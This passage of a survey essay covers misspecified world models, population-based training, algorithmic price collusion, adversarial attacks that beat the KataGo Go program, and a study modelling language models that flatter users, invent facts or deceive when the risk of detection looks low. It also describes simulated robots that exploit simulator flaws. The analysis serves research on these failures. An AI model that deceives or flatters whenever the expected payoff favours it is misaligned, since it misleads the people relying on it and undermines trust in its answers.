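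Jin compares the low-ability and high-ability models by measuring how many hypotheses in each come close to explaining the data. The volume of hypotheses with a divergence below ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. λ is 1/2 for the low-ability model, which needs one coincidence, and 1 for the high-ability model, which needs two. After *t* observations, the odds favour the low-ability model by a factor of roughly *t*^(1 − 1/2), or about 100 after 10,000 observations. The worker ends up using the low-ability model whatever the priors and the switching threshold.

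The choice between the two explanations matters because they agree only about the present job. In a version where the worker considers moving to a job that seems less demanding, a cheap move looks worthwhile under the high-ability explanation but not under the low-ability one. The choice of explanation therefore determines the worker's decision without any evidence about the new job.

If the fit worsens slowly enough as *q* and *c* move away from *d*, the high-ability model has the smaller coefficient and persists instead of the simpler one. Jin also shows that no model with a continuum of hypotheses can persist against every rival, because another model can always have a smaller coefficient.

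When the worker's own choices produce the data, the same preference for simple explanations can keep even a worker whose set of models includes the true one switching between two jobs forever. In this example, the worker learns the truth each time they take the second job, but data from the first job then lead them back to the simpler explanation. This happens only for a set of true values that has zero probability under the worker's prior.

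### World models trained for return

In reinforcement learning, an agent that plans with a learned world model usually trains the model to predict the next state, then uses it to look for actions with a high return. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a model can predict well yet lead to poor choices of action. They altered a trained model so that its likelihood stayed high while the controller that relied on it did much worse. The likelihood counts every recorded situation equally, but a controller may depend on accurate predictions in only a few of them. Their first remedy was to give more weight in training to the situations that matter for the task.

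Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much of the environment a model has to capture. Planning methods often use a model only to calculate the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies π and a set of value functions *v*, if it always gets this sum right:

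$$\tilde r_\pi+\gamma \tilde P_\pi v=r_\pi+\gamma P_\pi v$$

Here *r*_π is the expected reward, *P*_π gives the probabilities of the next state, γ is the discount factor, and the tilde marks the model's versions. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a room worth 0 or a room worth 10. A model in which it always leads to a room worth 5 is wrong about every outcome, but it gives the action the correct value. Fewer models pass the test as the sets of policies and value functions grow, and if the sets contain every policy and every value function, only a model identical to the true environment passes.

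This kind of inaccuracy can be deliberate. A network with limited capacity may perform better if it ignores details that no decision depends on, such as the texture of a wall. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero trains its model to predict rewards, values and moves, but not the next position on the board. Kang and colleagues made a similar choice when they trained their video world model on its controllers' success.

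Training a model for value can also introduce errors. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual losses, including MuZero's, do not always recover the correct model or the correct values. In the example of the two rooms, suppose the model draws a room at random, and training penalises the squared difference between that room's value and the value of the room the agent enters. A perfectly accurate model draws the wrong room half the time, for an average penalty of 50. A model that always predicts a third room, worth 4, has an average penalty of 26, so training selects it, although the action is worth 5. Voelcker and colleagues propose corrections to the losses, and find that calibrated models of random outcomes have advantages even where a deterministic model can predict values accurately.

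A wrong value is harmless as long as it does not change which action looks best. The seller that believes the intercept is 28 and the slope is 5/2 underestimates its revenue but still charges the best price. If each unit costs 1 to make, the low price still earns more, 34 against 18, but this seller expects 23 from the low price and 27 from the high one, so it charges 10. Its error leads to the wrong price whenever the unit cost is between 0.8 and 1.5. If costs always stayed below 0.8 during selection, the error would not affect the seller's payoff, so selecting by payoff could not detect it.

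The agent's own improvement can cause the same trouble. Value equivalence holds only for the policies and value functions in the chosen sets, and an agent that learns may move outside them. The agent therefore needs to keep retraining the model on data from its new policy. Developers of MuZero-style agents often add a second loss for predicting the next state, so that the model retains some information not needed for current decisions. Population-based training, which scores agents by their results, would reward such information only once it improved those results.

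## Population-based training as a selection process

Population-based training applies selection to agents that are still learning. Training adjusts a neural network's weights, but someone has to choose the training settings (hyperparameters) beforehand, such as the learning rate, which determines how far each batch of data moves the weights. Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced, searches for good weights and good settings at the same time.

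### The algorithm

Every member of the population starts with random weights and settings, and then repeats four operations:

1. **Step.** The member trains its weights for a while under its current settings.
2. **Eval.** The program measures the member's performance, for example as its average score over the last ten games.
3. **Exploit.** Once the member has trained for long enough since its last change, the program compares it with the others. In one common version, a member in the bottom 20 per cent copies the weights and settings of a random member of the top 20 per cent.
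4. **Explore.** The program alters the copied settings but not the copied weights. It multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, or draws a new value from the original range.

Members do not wait for one another, and the best network at the end is the result.

The score used for selection can differ from the quantity that training improves. In a toy example by Jaderberg and colleagues, the goal is to make 1.2 − (*x*² + *y*²) as large as possible, starting from *x* = *y* = 0.9. Each of two workers trains on a substitute goal that depends on only one coordinate. Alone, a worker reduces that coordinate to zero and leaves the other at 0.9, so its true score stops at 0.39. If the weaker worker copies the stronger one's solution every four steps and then slightly changes direction, the workers reach the maximum of 1.2, with most of the gain coming from the copying.

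The main results were:

| Task | Population | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels in 3D | 40 | 93% of human score | 106% |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | 147% of human score | 181% |
| StarCraft II, 6 small games | 30 | 36% of human score | 39% |
| English–German translation (BLEU score) | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation (Inception score) | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The baseline was the same number of agents with random fixed settings in the games, and carefully tuned settings in the other two tasks. Populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes worse results, while 20 to 40 members were enough for consistent gains. On DeepMind Lab, copying both weights and settings worked better than copying either alone. Using PBT's final settings from the start of training did less well than PBT itself, so much of the benefit came from changing the settings during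 training.

None of these agents planned with a learned world model, and neither did the agents in many later uses of PBT. One such use is a 2025 project on self-play for driving agents, which *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) lists among PBT's users. The populations of eight language-model learners from 2026 are another recent use of PBT.

### Selection that looks only a short way ahead

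Doulazmi and colleagues studied how often PBT should select. They trained 32 agents on five simulated robots and let PBT replace the weakest quarter every million steps. For comparison, they trained 32 agents with random fixed settings and no selection. On a walking task, PBT led after 50 million steps, with a score of 3,822 against 3,309. After a billion steps it had reached only 3,870, while the best agent without selection scored 7,005. By then, PBT was behind on four of the five tasks and about level on the fifth.

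Doulazmi and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of collapse. The first involves settings such as the learning rate. A lower rate often raises the score at once because it refines what the agent already does, but it also makes the agent less likely to find a better way of moving. Selection keeps choosing the lower rate until the population can no longer leave a poor solution, such as running on one leg. The second is a loss of diversity, because repeated copying fills the population with near-identical agents. When the researchers kept all settings fixed and copied only weights, PBT still fell behind independent agents on some tasks, so bad settings cannot be the whole explanation.

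Their remedy divides the 32 agents into four groups, which apply selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps, respectively. If an agent in a slower group does better than one in a faster group, the faster group can copy its weights and settings. A slower group copies only weights from a faster one, which protects it from settings that help only briefly. This version scored 9,545 on the walking task and had the highest final score on all five tasks.

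Others have tried to protect agents that improve late. Valentin Dalibard and Max Jaderberg (2021) estimate an agent's long-run promise from how fast it improves. In *Generalized Population-Based Training for Hyperparameter Optimization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bai and Cheng (2024) compare agents in random pairs instead of ranking the whole population. The weaker agent copies the stronger one's weights and adjusts its own settings, using the difference between the two as a guide. Doulazmi and colleagues' approach needs fewer assumptions because it measures long-run performance directly, but it leaves poor agents running for longer.

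### Tuning agents that plan with a world model

*On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) applied PBT to agents that do have a learned world model. The agent, PETS, trains several networks to predict a robot's next state from its current state and action. A planner then generates hundreds of possible action sequences, uses the networks to predict their results, and improves the best ones over a few rounds. After each trial, the agent adds what happened to its records and retrains the networks.

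The experiments used five simulated robots and 80 or 300 trials per run. Zhang and colleagues tuned the settings for training the networks, such as the learning rate, separately from the settings for the planner, such as how many steps it looks ahead. Each search method could use about 40 full runs. PBT performed selection every four or five trials, using the average return over the last three.

Automatic tuning achieved 1.5 to 2 times the final return of expert settings on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and about ten times on HalfCheetah, which has to run as fast as possible. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks. But random search beat PBT on HalfCheetah when Zhang and colleagues tuned all settings together with twice the budget. Schedules of settings that PBT found in one run also transferred poorly to new runs.

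The large gain on HalfCheetah came from agents that had learned to cartwheel instead of run. The five best agents in the PBT population reached an average return of about 50,000, and some moved so fast that numerical overflow broke the simulator. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) attributes the cartwheel to earlier stumbling and flipping over. A variant of PBT that sent failing agents back to earlier checkpoints did not find the cartwheel, because it replaced agents that fell.

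The cartwheeling agents earned high returns in the simulator, so they succeeded by the measure that selection used. But the simulator is itself a model of physical bodies, and it is inaccurate at the speeds they reached. Selection on simulated returns cannot remove an agent for relying on a flaw in the simulator, and it favours the agent if the flaw raises its returns.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained 40 HalfCheetah agents with different planning horizons but the same kind of network, and compared the five best with the five worst. The worst agents' networks predicted their own recent data better than the best agents' networks predicted theirs. The worst agents kept falling over, and their networks had learned to predict falls. Their predictions were far worse on records of successful movement by other agents. Choosing agents by how well they predicted their own data would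 therefore have favoured the worst ones, which is a clear case of objective mismatch.

### What a neural world model leaves out

A large network can be misspecified even though it can approximate almost any function of its inputs. Its designers choose the inputs, the form of the output and the training loss, and these choices may rule out the truth.

Suppose a robot pushes a box across a floor that is dry on half of all days and wet on the others. The box slides 10 cm on a dry floor and 30 cm on a wet one. A network may be misspecified for this task in four ways:

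- **Missing state.** If the camera image doesn't show whether the floor is wet, no function of the image can predict the distance. The network can learn only how often each distance occurs, which depends on when the robot pushes. If the robot comes to do 80 per cent of its pushing on wet days, the average in its data rises from 20 cm to 26 cm, although the floor has not changed.
- **Assumed stationarity.** Training usually treats all records as results of one unchanging process. If the floor wears smooth over the years, old records bias the prediction.
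- **Training loss.** A network trained to minimise squared error predicts 20 cm, where the box never stops. The networks in PETS predict a normal distribution instead, but the best-fitting one still has its peak at 20 cm. Averaging several such networks helps little if they learn from much the same data.
- **Restricted architecture.** A network that sees only the current image can't use the fact that the last push went 30 cm, so it can't infer that the floor is wet today.

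More data would not correct any of these errors, and neither would most changes to the training settings. The learning rate and the number of passes through the data affect how close the network gets to its best-fitting belief. This matters a lot in practice, since most of the settings Zhang and colleagues tried for training the networks on Hopper and HalfCheetah led to almost no useful behaviour. But a better learning rate can't add a missing input or give the predicted distribution a second peak. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, is a partial exception, because reducing it lets the network represent more complicated functions, though only of the same inputs.

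Other settings limit the damage from a wrong world model without correcting it. A shorter planning horizon gives prediction errors less time to accumulate. For agents that train on both real experience and experience generated by their world model, the share of real data is also a setting. *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical argument for raising that share gradually.

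PBT can even make an error harmless by stopping the agent from learning. Suppose sellers allow intercepts from 28 to 32 and slopes from 3/2 to 5/2, and remember only the last season. Each alternates between a price of 2, which earns 68, and a price of 10, which earns 20. If those who have just earned 20 copy the beliefs and records of those who have just earned 68, all of them learn from sales at the low price, conclude that 10 is better, and earn 20 in the next season. They then alternate in step, and their average earnings stay at 44.

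If PBT also adjusts the learning rate, the result changes. A seller who hardly learns can keep the belief that leads to the low price and earn 68 for many seasons. Twenty cuts of 20 per cent reduce a learning rate to about 1 per cent of its original value, and selection would favour each cut that kept the seller at this better price for longer. The sellers would eventually earn nearly the maximum, but their belief would still lead them to the wrong price if each unit began to cost 1 to make.

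Changing the network itself is harder, because weights from one network do not fit into another of a different shape, so PBT usually keeps a single architecture. *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2022) starts a new generation of networks, with different widths and depths, whenever progress stalls. The new networks first learn partly by imitating the best old agent, and imitation is gradually phased out. The method changes the networks that choose actions and estimate values, since its agents have no world model to plan with. The same approach could give a world model more capacity, but someone would still have to supply the missing inputs.

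### How PBT differs from the evolutionary models

The evolutionary models from economics and PBT differ in most of the details that determine which errors survive:

| | Fudenberg and Lanzani | He and Libgober | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a newcomer inherits | A world model | A world model | Weights, and therefore beliefs, with altered settings |
| Whose data it learns from | Everyone's, from the previous generation | Its own | Its own, and its predecessors' if it copies their records |
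| Fitness | Average payoff of all who hold a world model | The same, once behaviour has settled | One agent's recent score |
| Opponents | None | Recognise its group and reply to its behaviour | None in many tasks, other learners in self-play |
| When selection acts | After beliefs fit the last generation's data | After beliefs and behaviour settle | During learning |
| Which variants arise | Mostly wider world models | Any world model | New settings, rarely new architectures |

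Inheriting beliefs can reverse the result of selection. Suppose that one world model always gives a score of 50, while another gives 100 in 30 per cent of training runs and 0 in the rest. In a large population, half the agents hold each model. If newcomers inherit only the world model and learn from scratch, agents with the second model average 30, and under the replicator dynamic their ratio to the others falls by 40 per cent per generation. PBT instead copies the agents that scored 100, along with what they learned. If the copies keep scoring 100 and the top fifth replaces the bottom fifth each round, the second model's share goes from 50 per cent to 45, 50, 70, 90 and 100 over five rounds.

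PBT therefore favours the world model whose best agents get the highest results, even if the average result across all agents with that model is poor. Fudenberg and Lanzani's selection rule excludes favouring a model with a poor average.

Copying beliefs also protects correct learners from bad luck. In the two-option problem, each had a 3/7 chance of wrongly giving up on the risky option, but ten independent learners would all give up in only about one in 4,800 cases. In the other cases, at least one learner persists, and those that gave up can copy its belief.

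Copying a better agent's records matters as well as copying its beliefs. When agents in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues copied a better agent's networks but kept their own records, performance on HalfCheetah fell by 75 per cent in runs that tuned the network-training settings and by 25 per cent in runs that tuned the planner. This is probably because the agent keeps retraining the copied network on data from its own earlier failures. Even when agents copy records too, each learns from one line of predecessors and not from the whole population. The unsuccessful agents' records disappear with them, so the remaining agents can't learn from failed experiments the way the residents did in Fudenberg and Lanzani's example with three coins. Doulazmi and colleagues mention a variant called SEARL that comes closer to pooling data, because all agents share one store of experience.

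Selection in PBT also acts much faster than under the replicator dynamic. Suppose one agent in a population of 40 is slightly better than the others, its copies keep that advantage, and scores contain no noise. In each round, the eight worst agents each copy one of the eight best at random, so the best agent's lineage roughly doubles until it has eight members and then grows by eight per round. It fills the population in about seven rounds in total. Under the replicator dynamic, an agent that earns 1 per cent more than the rest would need about 370 generations just to reach a majority.

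This speed is a risk when scores are noisy. In the two-option problem, an agent that always takes the risky option earns 0.70 on average, but in about 5 per cent of ten-round evaluations it scores below the safe option's 0.45. Even accurate scores can mislead if they are measured early in learning. He and Libgober assume that learning is much faster than selection, as do Borghi and co-authors in their 2026 model of PBT. That assumption poorly describes the runs in which PBT selected every million steps while agents without selection were still improving after hundreds of millions.

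### Which theoretical results apply

Because of these differences, few of the economists' results apply to PBT directly:

| Result | Main conditions | Do they hold in PBT? |
|---|---|---|
| An error about untried actions can survive any entrant | Entrants can adopt the residents' belief, and nobody is forced to experiment | Copying satisfies the first condition. The second fails while agents explore at random, but may hold once exploration fades |
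| A correct entrant removes costly errors that show up in the data | The correct world model arises and learns from the residents' data | Fails if inputs, loss and architecture are fixed and exclude the truth |
| Small extensions of a world model leave a uniformly strict equilibrium in place | Finitely many actions | Fails for robots with continuous movements, untested for games with a few buttons |
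| A better-fitting world model can earn less | The world models are wrong and agents extrapolate beyond their data | Often holds, though PBT rarely compares different world models |
| A dogmatic agent can displace a correct learner that gives up too early | Newcomers learn afresh from their own data | Fails, because copies inherit successful beliefs |
| A correct learner almost always settles on a wrong slope | Bayesian updating, and actions that change smoothly with beliefs | Untested for networks trained by gradient descent |
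| A correct world model is stable in a decision problem | It can identify the truth, and learning has settled | Usually fails on both counts |
| A wrong world model can gain by changing opponents' behaviour | Opponents recognise its holders and reply to them | Fails without opponents, untested in self-play |
| A wrong world model can need a critical mass | A game, with beliefs that settle before shares change | Fails without opponents, untested in self-play |

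The results about games could matter most in self-play. A network with memory could predict its opponent's behavior from the first few moves and adjust. An agent that overrates an aggressive strategy might then gain from this error, as the mistaken seller did.

A wrong world model is also more likely to reach critical mass by chance in a small population. In the investment game, it spreads only if its share exceeds 39.9 per cent. Chance would almost never raise a tiny share to that level in a population of a million, but in a population of ten only four agents need to hold the wrong model, and a few lucky evaluations could produce them.

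## What trained AI agents and pricing algorithms show

Many firms let software set their prices. A common method is to fit a demand curve to the firm's own past prices and sales, charge the price that looks most profitable, and fit the curve again. The curve often leaves out competitors' prices, which can be hard to collect. If the firm has competitors, its world model is misspecified, because its sales also depend on their prices, which the model cannot represent.

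### Sellers that leave out their rivals

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) models a market with two sellers who have no costs. A seller that charges *p* while its rival charges *q* sells 1 − *p* + *q*/2 units on average. If both sellers know this, they each charge the Nash equilibrium (competitive) price of 2/3 and earn 0.444. Their combined earnings are highest when both charge 1, which earns them 0.5 each.

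Suppose both sellers leave out the rival's price and fit a straight line to their own records. If the two prices have varied independently, the rival's effect averages out. Each seller then learns the true slope of −1 and chooses its best reply to the rival's average price, which leads both to 2/3. But if the prices have always moved together, then whenever a seller raised its price, the rival did too, which brought back half of the lost sales. Each seller therefore infers a slope of −1/2 and charges 1, the joint-monopoly price, without intending to collude. Their wrong models fit the data perfectly as long as the prices keep moving together.

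More generally, let *r* be the average change in the rival's price when a seller's own price rises by one unit. If *r* is the same for both sellers, they settle at

$$p=\frac{1}{1.5-0.5r}$$

If *r* is 0.5, the price is 0.8 and each seller earns 0.48. If the prices have moved in exactly opposite directions, *r* is −1, the price is 0.5 and each seller earns 0.375. The same misspecification can therefore raise or lower profits, depending on how the past prices moved.

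In *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) found that prices converge to the Nash equilibrium in some cases, to the cooperative solution in others, and in others to one of many points that depend on the initial conditions. Sellers can earn more than they would at the Nash equilibrium. But Baek and colleagues point out that this part of the analysis shows which prices can last, by constructing a short history that leads to each one, and not which prices sellers are likely to reach.

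Hansen, Misra and Pai, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied sellers whose algorithms run price experiments. Long-run prices are competitive if the results are noisy, but informative results lead to higher prices, which can reach the joint-monopoly price. Hansen and colleagues note that a seller that cannot see its rival's price cannot tell the effect of that price from noise. When there is little real noise, two copies of the same algorithm react the same way to nearly the same results, so their experiments synchronise and *r* approaches 1.

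In the model that Baek and colleagues study, prices can start to move together even though the sellers experiment independently. Each seller first charges random prices around some average, and then always charges the best price according to its fitted line. Suppose both averages are 0.5. The best reply to 0.5 is 0.625, so both sellers raise their prices. If only one did, its sales would fall by 0.125, but because both do, each seller's sales fall by only 0.0625. Customers therefore look less sensitive to price than they are, and both sellers raise their prices further.

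Baek and colleagues prove that prices end up above the competitive level whenever all sellers start on the same side of it and at similar enough prices. For two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible pairs of starting average prices meet this condition. If both sellers start with the same average price and their initial experiments were small, they eventually reach the joint-monopoly price when they start below the competitive price, and stay at their starting price when it is between the two. Larger initial experiments bring prices closer to the competitive level because they give each seller more records in which only its own price changed. In simulations where both sellers started at an average of 0.66, just below the competitive price, about a quarter of the runs stayed near that price and the rest moved close to 1. The effect also appeared in simulations using demand estimates from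 the Boston rental market, but these do not show that landlords there behave this way.

AI agents that learn at the same time often make the same omission, each treating the others as part of a fixed environment. Baek and colleagues review work on such agents that do not estimate a demand curve. Some learn to keep prices high, at least with certain learning rates, while one family of algorithms provably reaches the Nash equilibrium. Ignoring other agents therefore does not by itself determine who gains.

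### Whether a correct rival would take over

A seller that knew the true demand formula could exploit a rival that charges 1 by charging 0.75, its best reply. The seller would earn 0.56 and the rival 0.375. But the rival's records would then change, and so would its price.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, let both kinds of seller learn in the same market. "Oblivious" sellers leave out the rival's price. "Informed" sellers include it, so their world model is correct, and they predict the rival's next price from its past average. All of them add random variation to their prices in order to learn. In one simulated market, average sales are 2.5 − *p* + 0.6*q*, and each seller would earn 3.19 at the Nash equilibrium and 3.91 at the joint-monopoly price. Average earnings over 60,000 periods were:

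| Sellers in the market | Variance of price experiments | Oblivious seller earns | Informed seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two oblivious | 0.20, constant | 2.99 | – |
| Two oblivious | 0.05, constant | 3.16 | – |
| One of each | 0.10, constant for the oblivious seller and fading for the informed one | 3.09 | 3.19 |
| One of each, and the informed seller foresees the rival's exact price | The same | 3.14 | 3.41 |
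| Two informed | Fading | – | 3.19 |

Wu and Zeevi conclude that a seller does better with the correct model whatever its rival uses. But the oblivious seller earns 3.09 per period instead of 3.19 entirely because of its price experiments. Both sellers settle around the Nash price, and in this market, varying a price around its best level with a variance of 0.10 lowers earnings by 0.10 per period. The oblivious seller would also earn 3.19 if it could stop experimenting once it reached the Nash price.

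Wu and Zeevi make oblivious sellers experiment forever because each has an incentive to experiment more than its rivals. If one varies its price much more than the others do, its records become nearly as good as an informed seller's, while the others generally keep making costly mistakes. All of them therefore end up experimenting at a constant rate. Prices then converge to the Nash equilibrium, and every oblivious seller pays for its experiments. If experiments fade instead, two oblivious sellers may settle at any of many different prices. In simulations where both sellers' experiments faded at the same rate, most pairs ended up above the Nash price.

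The effect of selection therefore depends on how much the oblivious sellers experiment. In the market from Baek and colleagues, pairs of oblivious sellers in many separate towns could charge 1 and earn 0.5 each. If an informed seller arrived in one town, it would earn 0.56 at first, so quick selection would favour it. If prices in its town then fell to the competitive level, it would earn only 0.444, less than the oblivious sellers in the other towns. By He and Libgober's standard, the wrong model would then resist the correct one. But if the oblivious sellers keep experimenting, as Wu and Zeevi expect, they earn less than the Nash payoff when paired with each other, and informed sellers spread.

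In the row with perfect foresight, a wrong model gains in a different way. The informed seller adjusts to every price the oblivious seller tries, so the oblivious seller's records show what each price earns after that adjustment. The oblivious seller thus learns from data roughly what the seller with the "illusion of control" was certain of from the start. It settles at the price a well-informed leader would choose, and would earn 3.22 without its experiments. If the variance of its experiments were below about 0.038, it would still earn more than the 3.19 that informed sellers earn from each other, which is enough for a rare entrant to gain. Perfect foresight is unrealistic when prices contain random experiments, and Wu and Zeevi treat it as an upper limit on what better forecasts could achieve.

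### What self-play did not show the Go programs

Programs that learn a board game by playing against themselves also produce their own data. Self-play has made Go programs much stronger than any human. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, a leading program, that won more than 97 per cent of its games against it at superhuman settings. The opponent did not play Go well in general. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

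KataGo has the exact rules of Go, so it correctly models how a move changes the board, but it misjudged who was winning. Strong programs probably build and attack such rings very rarely in self-play, and when a ring does appear, both sides misjudge it in the same way. The error resembles a self-confirming belief, since the program accurately evaluates the positions it normally reaches and is wrong about positions it hardly ever encounters. Selecting the version that wins the most games against its relatives would not remove a mistake they all share.

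Adding the missing positions to the training data only partly fixed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences: training on hand-built ring positions, training repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the network architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but new attackers beat every defended program, mostly by using other versions of the ring. The programs had learned to handle particular examples without learning the general rule for judging rings.

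### Flattery and deception as best replies to wrong beliefs

Xu and colleagues, in *Epistemic Traps*, use the economists' framework to explain why language models flatter users, invent facts and deceive. In their model of flattery, a user says something false, and the assistant either agrees with the user or corrects them. A human rater or a reward model then approves of agreement with probability *p*_S and of correction with probability *p*_H.

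The assistant's world model has a single unknown, θ. It assumes that agreement wins approval with probability θ and correction with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a rater who usually likes both or dislikes both. If the assistant agrees in a share σ of cases, its best-fitting belief is

$$\theta^*=\sigma p_S+(1-\sigma)(1-p_H)$$

It agrees if θ* is above one half and corrects if it is below.

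Suppose agreement wins approval 60 per cent of the time and correction 90 per cent. An assistant that always agrees learns a θ of 0.6, expects correction to succeed only 40 per cent of the time, and keeps agreeing. An assistant that always corrects learns a θ of 0.1 and keeps correcting. With mixed behaviour, the belief favours agreement only if the assistant already agrees more than 80 per cent of the time. The four possible cases form what Xu and colleagues call a phase diagram:

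| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Long-run behaviour with the wrong model | Behaviour if the assistant knows both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Corrects | Corrects |
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Agrees | Agrees |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Either, depending on past behaviour | Whichever wins more approval |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | No single action lasts | Whichever wins more approval |

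In the last case, each answer produces data that favour the other, as with the seller that kept switching between prices of 2 and 10. Xu and colleagues describe such behaviour using Berk-Nash rationalizability, a concept developed by Esponda and Pouzo. The method starts with all possible actions and repeatedly removes those that are not a best reply to any belief that could fit data from the remaining actions. Every action that a learner keeps returning to must survive this process, even if the learner's behaviour never settles. The same mathematics applies to invented facts if a fluent falsehood replaces agreement and a less polished truth replaces correction.

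Xu and colleagues attribute the third case to misspecification, but they compare the assistant with one that already knows both approval rates. An assistant that had to learn the two rates separately would have a correct world model, yet it could still keep agreeing if it had never tried correcting and wrongly expected correction to win less approval. Selection could remove the error from either kind of assistant. Correcting assistants would win approval 90 per cent of the time and agreeing ones 60 per cent, so population-based training would copy the correcting assistants, along with their beliefs.

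If the two rates were reversed, so that correcting users won approval 60 per cent of the time and agreeing with them won it 90 per cent of the time, the same selection would spread flattery. An assistant that knew both rates would agree with users, while one with the wrong model could go on correcting them and win approval less often. Selecting for approval removes errors about what raters approve of, including this one, which was keeping the assistant honest.

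The model of deception has the same feature. The assistant can act honestly for a payoff of 10, or deceive for 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches it. Deception has the higher average payoff only if the risk of detection is below 45 per cent. An assistant whose world model allows only risks up to 10 per cent always deceives, however often it gets caught, while one whose world model allows only risks above 90 per cent never does. Xu and colleagues recommend building in this kind of pessimism, because it keeps the assistant honest whatever the true risk is. But if the true risk were 10 per cent, deception would average 80 and honesty 10, so selection on payoffs would remove the pessimistic assistant. Building in pessimism therefore works only if nothing in the training process can select a less pessimistic model.

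A third assistant allows for a risk of being caught anywhere from 10 to 60 per cent, and the true risk is above 45. Xu and colleagues call its honesty brittle because deception is still rationalizable. This overstates the danger for a Bayesian learner that keeps all its records. If it starts by deceiving, it gets caught often enough to switch to honesty, and once it is honest it sees nothing that would make it switch back. Esponda and Pouzo proved only that lasting behaviour must be rationalizable, so deception can be rationalizable without lasting.

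### What the prompting experiments tested

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models: two Qwen models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. No model's weights changed. After each choice, the program added the action and its reward to the prompt, which kept only the ten most recent results.

For flattery, the researchers varied how often correcting the user and agreeing with the user won approval. They used a ten-by-ten grid of approval rates, with ten runs of 50 steps at each point. The results followed the phase diagram. All six models almost always corrected the user when only correction usually won approval, and mostly agreed when only agreement usually won it. When both usually won approval, runs with the same rates often ended differently. When neither usually won approval, the models switched between the two answers most often.

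However, these patterns do not show that the models assumed a trade-off between agreement and honesty. A model could produce them without a world model by repeating an answer that won approval and changing it after disapproval. It would switch most often when both approval rates are low, rarely leave its first answer when both are high, and favour the better answer when one is high and the other low. A better test would give a model clear evidence about both approval rates and check whether good results for one answer still lowered its estimate for the other.

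In the deception experiment, the researchers stated the beliefs in the prompt. Models told to be overconfident deceived nearly every time, even as detection approached certainty, while those told to be pessimistic almost never deceived, even when there was no risk of detection. Models given the intermediate range of beliefs deceived less as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely when it exceeded 45 per cent. The short memory may explain part of this, because after ten honest steps the model could no longer see any record of being caught.

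The experiment shows that an instruction can outweigh contrary evidence within a conversation. This matters to anyone who controls an AI agent through prompts, but the experiment gives only weak support for claims about training. Xu and colleagues cite research that interprets learning within a prompt as a form of Bayesian inference, but training by gradient descent changes the network itself and may change which distinctions it can represent. A direct test would train models on approval for their own answers, with some starting from a habit of agreement and others from a habit of correction. It would then check whether both habits lasted when correction received more approval.

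The paper does not study selection between models either. Each run follows one model, and low-earning runs are never replaced by copies of higher-earning ones.

### Agents that learn a world model from their own actions

More recent agents do change their weights, and they learn their world models from data their own policies produce. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, trained language-model agents on text games such as ALFWorld, where a task might be to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet. The agent gets a reward only if it completes the whole task. At each step, its policy proposes several actions, and the agent carries out the first. A world model predicts what the agent would observe after each action, and a second network, the critic, estimates the chance of success from there. The policy then learns from how these estimates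 compare, as well as from the final reward.

This raised the success rate from 63.5 to 87.5 per cent on ALFWorld and from 39.3 to 52.9 per cent on ScienceWorld, a harder set of tasks, with a similar number of real steps. The finished agent acts without the world model.

The world model learns only from actions the policy took but is used to evaluate actions the policy did not take, so the method could have reinforced its own errors. Gao and colleagues limit this risk by testing the evaluations against real outcomes. For each training task, the agent plays one main episode and three branches, each of which forces it to try a different action at a randomly chosen step. Training gives a new comparison more weight the more often earlier comparisons with a similar margin turned out to be right.

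The tests also showed that the comparisons needed such a check. Of 195 pairs of actions with different estimated chances of success, the critic ranked only 57 per cent correctly, though it was right on 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action had always led to success and the other never had. In a separate test, a world model exactly predicted 99.7 per cent of new observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26 per cent of those that revealed new objects. This model had also trained on actions the policy did not choose, which gave it an advantage over the one in the full method. Some of these failures are unavoidable, because nothing the agent has seen determines what is in a closed cabinet. Even so, using this world model and the critic to choose among four proposals raised success from 56.9 to 66.4 per cent, which was most of the gain achieved when the critic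 judged the real results (70.4 per cent).

Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, trained a population of agents inside a learned world model to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks have to work together. They wanted to produce partners with different habits, so that another agent could practise with all of them. Each new agent learns, mostly through simulated games, to do well with a copy of itself and badly with the earlier agents. The researchers call this population-based training, but it does not replace weak agents with copies of strong ones.

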